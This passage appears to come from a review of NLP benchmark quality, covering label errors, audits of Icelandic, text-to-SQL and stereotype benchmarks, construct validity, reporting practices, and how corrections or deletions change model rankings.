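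Re-annotating a benchmark sometimes changes the original task. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a complete re-annotation of the validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark in which each photo has one label. The annotators found that a single label makes sense only for some of the photos. For the rest, they allowed several labels and revised the class definitions. Multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points on the new labels, while models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2. This is probably because the models trained on ImageNet had already learned the patterns in the old labels, while the multimodal models had been marked wrong for answers that the new labels accept.

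The same work finds error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in benchmarks derived from ImageNet than in ImageNet itself. Land and Bikel found that newer benchmarks contain mistakes copied from older datasets of mathematics problems and exam questions. An auditor can save effort by first checking where the items came from and whether somebody has already corrected the source.

### Twelve Icelandic benchmarks

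Few audits apply one procedure to a whole set of benchmarks. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) did this for Icelandic in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examining 12 of the benchmarks behind two public language-model leaderboards. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each sampled item as valid, flawed (for example misspelled) or severely flawed (for example a wrong answer or a poor machine translation).

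They say that they took 250 random items from any dataset with more than 250 and 10% from the others, but their figures match a rule of 10% of each dataset, up to 250 items. The samples range from 20 to 250 items. Agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's α that treats the labels as a scale, ranged from 0.22 to 0.74.

| Benchmark | How it was made | Sample | α | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
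| HellaSwag | machine translation | 250 | 0.22 | no valid items |
| MMLU | machine translation | 28 | 0.31 | under 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval version | machine translation | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind version | machine translation | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | questions written by a language model | 250 | 0.71 | under half valid |
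| WinoGrande | human translation and adaptation | 109 | 0.54 | none severely flawed |

Agreement on HellaSwag was low only because the annotators differed over how bad the items were. None of them called any item valid. The MMLU result is based on 28 items, so it is much less precise and would still be compatible with a true share of 20% valid items.

Some of the faults are obvious. In a reading test that was supposed to use only human translators, the country Turkey appears as *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird. One science question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Another science question calls Louis Pasteur "Louis Guðmundsson".

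The audit also found off-target items. EuroEval, one of the leaderboards, uses a corpus of proofread Icelandic to test whether models can recognise ungrammatical sentences, and counts any sentence that a proofreader changed as ungrammatical. But 39 of the 250 sampled items (about 16%, with an interval of 11% to 20%) were corrections of style. The proofreaders weren't careless, since their job was to correct the text, not to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The other leaderboard appears to have filtered the same corpus by type of error.

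Ingimundarson and colleagues list several weaknesses in their own study. The annotators knew which benchmarks were machine-translated and may have judged them more harshly. The labels don't distinguish a wrong answer, which certainly affects scores, from clumsy Icelandic that a model can still understand. They left out two datasets that some of them had helped to make, which avoids one bias but leaves their own work unexamined. Where a dataset had several parts, they sampled the training part, so the error rates describe the scored items only if the scored part was made the same way. They did not measure whether the flaws change the ranking of models.

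### Whether corrections change the rankings

Measuring that requires running the same systems on the old and the corrected items. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin et al. (2026) examined two benchmarks in which a system translates a question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of those they could check in the other benchmark. They then drew 100 examples at random from the larger BIRD set that the leaderboard uses, corrected 48 of them, and reran 16 systems.

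After the corrections, the leader fell to seventh place and the runner-up to eleventh. A system called CHESS rose from seventh to a tie for first, as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. The systems ranked in a similar order on the 100 original examples and on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.85), so the sample was reasonably representative. After the corrections, the correlation with the original order was 0.32. In several examples the gold query had counted duplicate rows. CHESS had answered these correctly but lost the points, while SFT CodeS-15B had repeated the annotators' mistake in two cases and got credit.

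The effect looks real, but its size is uncertain. With 16 systems, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The researchers also rewrote 19 of the 100 questions, many because they were ambiguous, so part of the change comes from giving systems a clearer task. They revised each item until an assistant built on OpenAI's o3 model agreed, for up to three rounds, which could favour systems that interpret questions as o3 does.

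*RePOPE* (2025) relabelled all of POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and found similarly large changes in the results. Some models with the best F1 scores dropped to the bottom of the ranking. In one part of the benchmark, the number of false positives almost doubled for most models, because the old labels had listed objects that weren't there.

Correcting labels doesn't always change rankings. The name recognisers that Rueda and colleagues rescored after correcting CoNLL-2003 kept their order. A ranking changes when errors hurt some systems more than others. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found such a pattern in ten widely used test sets, where larger models matched the wrong labels on mislabelled items more often than smaller models did, and the correct labels less often.

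Deleting bad items takes less work than repairing them, but the result is harder to interpret. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an audit by Balepur and colleagues, who removed badly written questions from multiple-choice benchmarks. Model rankings changed more than after random deletions. However, the remaining questions may cover different topics or be easier, so the change can't be attributed to the flaws alone. Repairing each question and rerunning every model on both versions would give better evidence, but automatic repair isn't reliable yet. When language models rewrote flawed questions, 56% to 68% of the rewrites had new flaws.

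A list of wrong labels can also reveal that a model has learned the benchmark itself. Land and Bikel checked how often each model agreed with the labels they had identified as wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a highly ranked model trained to judge the quality of answers, agreed with 78% of them, while its peers averaged 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark's items or data derived from them, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone can't show which.

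## Judging whether a benchmark supports the claims made from it

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if every label is correct. The prepositions marked as metaphors in the metaphor corpus are correct under its guidelines, but finding them reveals little about whether a system understands a figure of speech. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with personality tests, since nobody can observe a personality directly to check the test against it. They call a test valid if its scores support the claims people make from them, and they split the question of validity into narrower ones.

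| Type of validity | Question | Annotation example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the items cover the construct? | If the guidelines exclude generic nouns, the benchmark covers only part of coreference. |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same thing? | Two hate-speech corpora should put the same detectors near the top. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of something else? | A score for detecting hate speech shouldn't be almost the same as a score for spotting swear words. |
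| Predictive | Do the scores predict what they should? | The program that finds the most personal details in a test corpus should leave the fewest names in the records a hospital releases. |

A benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another. For example, the metaphor corpus suits the linguists who built it better than the people who test software on it.

### A legal benchmark and a one-line rule

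Researchers can test a benchmark's discriminant validity by checking how well a crude rule scores without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) did this in *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* for benchmarks in which a system reads the facts of a criminal case and ranks earlier judgments by relevance. People tend to read a high score on these benchmarks as a sign of legal reasoning.

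One ranking rule puts every judgment with the same criminal charge as the query first and breaks ties with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. On the LeCaRDv2 benchmark, this rule closed 99.2% of the gap between BM25 alone and the best trained system. It works because the annotation guidelines reserve the top relevance grades for cases that match on the key elements of the crime, and those elements largely determine the charge. Judgments that shared the query's charge got a high relevance grade 97% of the time, compared with 22% for those that didn't.

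About a quarter of the trained system's lead over BM25 came from distinctions finer than the charge, which the rule can't make. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system beat BM25 by 0.103 on the full set and by 0.026 when it ranked only judgments with the same charge. The rule closed 84.3% of the gap on an older version of the benchmark, but on a third benchmark, with only 40 queries, it scored below the best trained system. These results show that a system could get most of the LeCaRDv2 score by relying on the charge, though Liu and colleagues note that they don't show that any system does.

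### The audit of stereotype benchmarks

The best-known validity audit in the field concerns four benchmarks that test whether language software reproduces stereotypes. Winogender and WinoBias use coreference. Their sentences mention people by occupation, and they test whether a system links a pronoun to a different person when the pronoun's gender changes. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test language models directly. One part of StereoSet gives a sentence with a blank and three words to fill it, which produce a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) pairs a sentence that stereotypes a group with one that does so less, and scores how often a model assigns the more stereotyping sentence the higher probability.

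Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, asked what each benchmark's makers meant by a stereotype and whether the test items captured it. They read the items themselves and built up an inventory of pitfalls, some in the idea of stereotyping and some in the sentences. These are some of the main kinds, and all the examples except the salmon are invented:

- The item expresses no stereotype about people. The title comes from an item that mentions Norwegian salmon, and a remark about a fish is not a stereotype about Norwegians.
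- The two sentences don't contrast. "Grandmothers can't use computers" has an opposite, but "Grandmothers like soup" isn't it.
- The groups aren't comparable, as when one sentence is about Norwegians and the other is about teachers.
- The sentences differ in more than the group. If one also has a spelling mistake or a rarer word, a model may prefer the other for that reason.
- The sentence makes no sense, or is so clumsy that nobody would write it.

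Depending on the benchmark, between 0% and 58% of the items were free of all the pitfalls. These figures depend on how long and how strict the inventory is, and an item with a minor fault may still provide some information. But the metric averages over all the pairs, so a model's preference for one sentence of a meaningless pair counts as much as any other preference. The average doesn't show how many such pairs it includes.

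Before CrowS-Pairs was released, crowd workers validated samples from it and from StereoSet. They approved 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items, against 62% for the comparable part of StereoSet, and the paper concluded that CrowS-Pairs was substantially more reliable. That may be true, but a crowd worker can confirm that a sentence sounds like a stereotype without noticing that its partner changes two things at once, so the crowd workers and the auditors were probably judging different things.

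Later work supports the auditors. According to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), CrowS-Pairs now carries a disclaimer about its reliability. The survey also cites a study in which small edits to Winogender that hardly affect the meaning, such as swapping in a synonym or adding an adjective, drastically changed the bias scores. *StereoDetect* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting stereotypes, reuses part of StereoSet only after revising it because of its "many pitfalls". CrowS-Pairs is still in use and appears in a 2026 audit discussed below.

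### Why practitioners disagree about validity

Subramonian and colleagues distinguish between defining a task and measuring performance on it. For example, an objection to a stereotype benchmark can concern its idea of a stereotype or only its sentences. In their survey, practitioners rated the clarity of eight task definitions from 1 to 6. Sentiment analysis and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) were rated least clear, with individual ratings from 2 to 6, while coreference and translation were rated clearer.

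The good rating for coreference is odd, since the large coreference datasets disagree about generic nouns, singletons and "X is Y" sentences. The rating may be good because most practitioners know the task through OntoNotes and take its rules as the definition. Subramonian and colleagues point out that benchmarks can change people's idea of a task. Question answering used to mean finding an answer in a large collection of documents, but after the SQuAD benchmark became popular, many people took it to mean answering questions about a given passage.

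In a survey of 46 practitioners, the tasks they considered more clearly defined tended to get better ratings for their datasets and metrics, though the link was weak for metrics. The practitioners saw translation as well defined but thought poorly of the ways of scoring it, so a clear definition doesn't guarantee good measurement. The survey was small, and 32 of the respondents were academic researchers, so it is weak evidence about people who choose systems for a company.

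### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark makers address such questions. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language model benchmarks, and 29 experts read the 445 papers that qualified. Nearly all of these had a weakness in at least one area. The table lists their eight recommendations alongside their findings.

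| Recommendation | What it asks of the makers | What the review found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the phenomenon | Say what the benchmark covers and leaves out, and measure its parts separately | 78.2% give a definition, and nearly half of those definitions are contested |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check whether other demands, such as a strict output format, affect the score | 21.1% require a structured format such as JSON for at least some answers |
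| Build a representative dataset | Define the range of possible items and sample from it | 17.1% use random sampling |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare scores with the original | 42.6% reuse data from earlier benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Test whether models have seen the items, and keep some items back | no figure |
| Use statistics to compare models | Give the sample size and the uncertainty of each score | 16.0% give uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
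| Analyse the errors | Find out whether models fail because of the phenomenon or something else | no figure |
| Justify validity | Give reasons for each step from the definition to the metric | 53.4% offer evidence of validity |

The 16% is the most alarming figure and the easiest to improve. On 500 items, a system with 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Readers need to know at least this margin of error to judge whether a two-point lead on such a benchmark is progress, and most papers don't report it.

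Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get, is also common, though the review gives two figures for it. In the results section, 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" in part, for a total of 39%, but in the recommendations section the total is 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The numbers in those questions were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it handles large numbers.

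The review is itself an annotation project. One expert coded most of the papers, and on the 46 that two people read, agreement averaged κ = 0.52 (using a version of κ that assumes chance agreement is uniform), so the percentages are approximate. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues illustrate their checklist with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and reported results over several runs, but they did not hold back any items or analyse the errors. Solving the problems takes both reading comprehension and reasoning, which the benchmark doesn't separate. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating the same scores as a measure of "logical reasoning".

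### What annotation papers leave out

Nobody can apply such a checklist to a benchmark whose makers don't describe how they made it. The usual evidence of quality for human-annotated benchmarks is a single agreement score, which Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) consider insufficient in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They divide annotation into the four stages that social scientists use for any measurement: defining the concept, building an instrument (here the guidelines and the interface), applying it, and questioning the results.

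Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on annotation quality but found few accounts of how teams make their decisions. So in late 2025 they interviewed ten researchers for an hour each. All ten had annotated data themselves and nine had also managed annotators, on projects in law, education and general machine learning. The interviewees described their projects step by step, including the problems they ran into and how they responded. Ten researchers in North America are enough to identify kinds of problems but not to estimate how common they are. Harvey and colleagues present the interviews as a supplement to the review.

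Bad labels can come from error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity or annotator identity. In the benchmarks described earlier, an overlooked name would be an error, and a guideline that doesn't settle whether a possessive ending belongs to the name would be ambiguous. The Icelandic science question that repeats one word 399 times is impossible to answer. Whether a tweet is offensive is partly subjective, and the gap between liberal and conservative annotators on the minimum wage reflects annotator identity. All five lower agreement in the same way, but they need different remedies.

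To find the source, a reader has to know who the annotators were and what they were told. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often papers report this information, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
| --- | --- |
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
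| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report the size and staffing of an annotation project but omit the details a reader needs to judge which rule the labels follow. The survey by Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych gave a higher figure for guidelines than Kunilovskaya and colleagues did, but it counted them more generously and covered only papers that introduce datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also include papers in which people rate a model's output. Those papers consistently report less, which is unfortunate because a paper's main claim often depends on such ratings.

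The model agreed with the final human labels about as well as people agreed with each other (an α of 0.61 against 0.59). Neither figure is high. People disagreed most about details that papers describe vaguely, such as recruitment, expertise and whether the guidelines are available, so those rows of the table are less certain. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also note that a missing detail doesn't mean the team skipped the step. For example, a team may have held a training session without reporting it.

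In 2022 the main NLP conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, a form that authors must fill in. To see whether it improved reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that apply. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, was slightly higher again in 2022, and then rose more slowly. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The checklist may have written down habits that were already spreading, and with no comparison group, nobody can say what would have happened without it. Still, the result is a reason for modest expectations of the longer checklist from Bean and colleagues, who suggest that authors publish it as an appendix and explain each item they skip.

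Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, collected 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 that criticise NLP evaluation and sorted the criticisms into 22 types, including construct validity and whether gold labels are defensible. Many of the 22 are missing from the checklists of conferences and other institutions. Some have also faded from the literature, although nobody has solved them.

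### Audits can fail too

An audit is also a measurement, and it can go wrong without any sign in the published numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, demonstrate this with their own mistakes. They were running a common kind of validity check, in which auditors edit the items of a benchmark and watch the score. Edits to the surface, such as new formatting or a paraphrase, should leave it alone. Edits to the construct, such as turning a harmful statement into a harmless one, should move it. They combined the two into a ratio,

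$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{construct}}|}{\max(|\Delta_{\text{format}}|,\ |\Delta_{\text{paraphrase}}|,\ 0.01)},$$

where each Δ is the average change in score after that kind of edit. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the benchmark responds to the right thing. They tried it on five safety benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Five kinds of failure turned up.

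| Failure | What happened | How it looked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits that never arrive | The code changed the answer labels in a place that the scoring program didn't read, so on two benchmarks every "edited" prompt was identical to the original | The model seems perfectly stable |
| Faulty reading of answers | A program that searched the model's text for its answer recognised only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted the rest as wrong | A change in phrasing looks like a change in knowledge |
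| Unfaithful scoring | The code treated the stereotyping sentence in each CrowS-Pairs item as the correct answer | Mistral's "accuracy" of 99% looks like excellent fairness |
| Broken pairing | The margin of error came from resampling the original and edited items separately, although they are versions of the same items | The ratio was about 9.5, with an interval 26.4 wide |
| Wrong kind of metric | On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should not change its answer when the group in the question changes, and the ratio penalises it for that | A change of 0.00 could mean a useless benchmark or a perfectly fair model |

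Li and colleagues interpret the 99% on CrowS-Pairs as a nearly total preference for stereotypes, but it may reflect the order of the options. The code always listed the stereotyping sentence first, so a model that habitually chose the first option would get the same result. A similar fault in how TruthfulQA was loaded always put the correct answers first and had given Qwen a perfect score of 1.000. A third possible explanation for the BBQ result is that Qwen was unable to do the task, since it scored 34% on questions with three options, which is about chance.

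The evidence for the pairing problem is the weakest of the five because it comes from a model that was later dropped and includes no before-and-after comparison on the same data.

After fixing the edits that never reached the model, the researchers introduced another bug when they changed how the program scored ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements. The program now compared the probabilities of two answer words but had access only to the model's 50 most likely words. Usually neither answer was among them, so the program recorded both as impossible and defaulted to the more common label. Formatting and paraphrases then appeared to have no effect at all, which made the ratio look excellent. The researchers noticed the bug only when they looked at the probabilities for individual items.

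One study recommends that auditors publish a log of every bug, including the wrong number it produced, how someone found it, and how much the fix changed the result. It also proposes six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of the study's ten results passes all six, and none could, since two of the checks are still only proposals. The study covers two small models and one team's code, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

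Automated repair of the benchmarks themselves has a similar record, and rewritten questions often have new flaws. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found this in *BenchMarker*, which checks multiple-choice questions against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams. They gave three language models questions from TruthfulQA with a list of each question's faults, and asked for corrected versions.

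| Model | Two or more faults, before → after | No faults after | At least one new fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% → 68% | 26% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% → 64% | 32% | 68% |

The rewriting helped overall, but language models also judged the results, and their judgements are only moderately reliable. The best single model had a κ of 0.53 against human labels on questions from NLP benchmarks. If a judge checked each question against 19 rules and had an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a breach of each, then 1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 32% of faultless questions would appear to have at least one fault. Some of the "new" faults are probably false alarms like these.

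Repairs published by other teams show the same pattern. MMLU-Pro used language models to write more wrong answers for a popular exam benchmark, to make it harder. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the correct answer is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong answer. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions in which a supposedly wrong answer is correct rose from 10% to 22%. Accuracy fell, as intended, but partly because the tested models had to choose between two right answers.

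Repairing a question may also change what it tests. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* describes a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts found 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. The same review recalculates the accuracy of a tool for detecting flawed questions. The tool scored 94.1%, but a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 93.1%.

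### When a crude benchmark is good enough

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still see little need for better benchmarks. Most people use a benchmark to choose between systems, and for that it only has to rank them correctly. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier.

Some simple arithmetic supports the sceptic. Suppose a test has yes-or-no labels and a share *e* of them is wrong at random. A system with true accuracy *p* then scores

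$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p,$$

which rises with *p* as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 10% wrong labels, true accuracies of 80% and 70% become 74% and 66%. The gap shrinks, so it takes more items to detect, but the order stays the same on average.

Off-target items don't necessarily change the ranking of systems either, although they count towards the overall score. If only 30% of items test the target ability and the better system has a true lead of 10 points on them, it can trail by up to 4 points on the rest and still have the higher overall score. A system that is better at one language task is often better at related tasks, so it will frequently stay within that limit.

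Some evidence supports the sceptic. The teams in the 2020 metaphor competition ranked almost identically under a broad and a narrow definition of metaphor. In the legal benchmark, the trained system still beat BM25 among cases with the same charge. Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, then deleted every question that exists online or that a model can guess from the options alone. The ranking did not change, but the deletions moved no model's score by more than 1.4 points, so this was not a severe test.

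Deleting questions with two or more writing faults did change it.

| Model | Rank on all questions | Rank without badly written questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6 | 5 |
| The other four models | 7 to 10 | the same |

The rankings change only among the top six models, whose scores on the full set lie within about five points of each other. The four weaker models keep their places. This suggests that a crude benchmark can separate strong systems from weak ones but can't distinguish between strong systems, which is what people usually consult a leaderboard for.

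The arithmetic also depends on assumptions that often fail. Real label errors aren't random, and systems trained on the same conventions repeat them, which is probably why correcting a sample of database queries reordered a whole leaderboard. A system that leads on target items doesn't always lead on non-target items, as tests of coreference models on Quiz Bowl questions showed. Even a correct ranking supports only claims about which system is better. A hospital that wants to know whether a program misses 1% or 10% of patients' names needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

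An experiment can test whether a benchmark ranks systems correctly. Researchers could score perhaps 20 systems of different kinds, some of them close in performance, on both the benchmark and a measure closer to the real aim, such as a carefully checked sample of target items or results from actual use. They would then count how many of the 190 pairs of systems the two measures rank in the same order, separately for pairs with large and small gaps, and repeat the count on random samples of items to see how much disagreement chance alone produces. If the measures agree on nearly all pairs more than, say, three points apart on the benchmark, users can trust gaps of that size even if some of its items are flawed.

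Few benchmark makers do anything like this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others of the same kind and 31.2% with a more realistic setting, and these comparisons can be much looser than the one described above. The result would also go out of date, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers pick the methods that do well on it, including any that do well only on its off-target items. The experiment therefore has to include systems built after that point.
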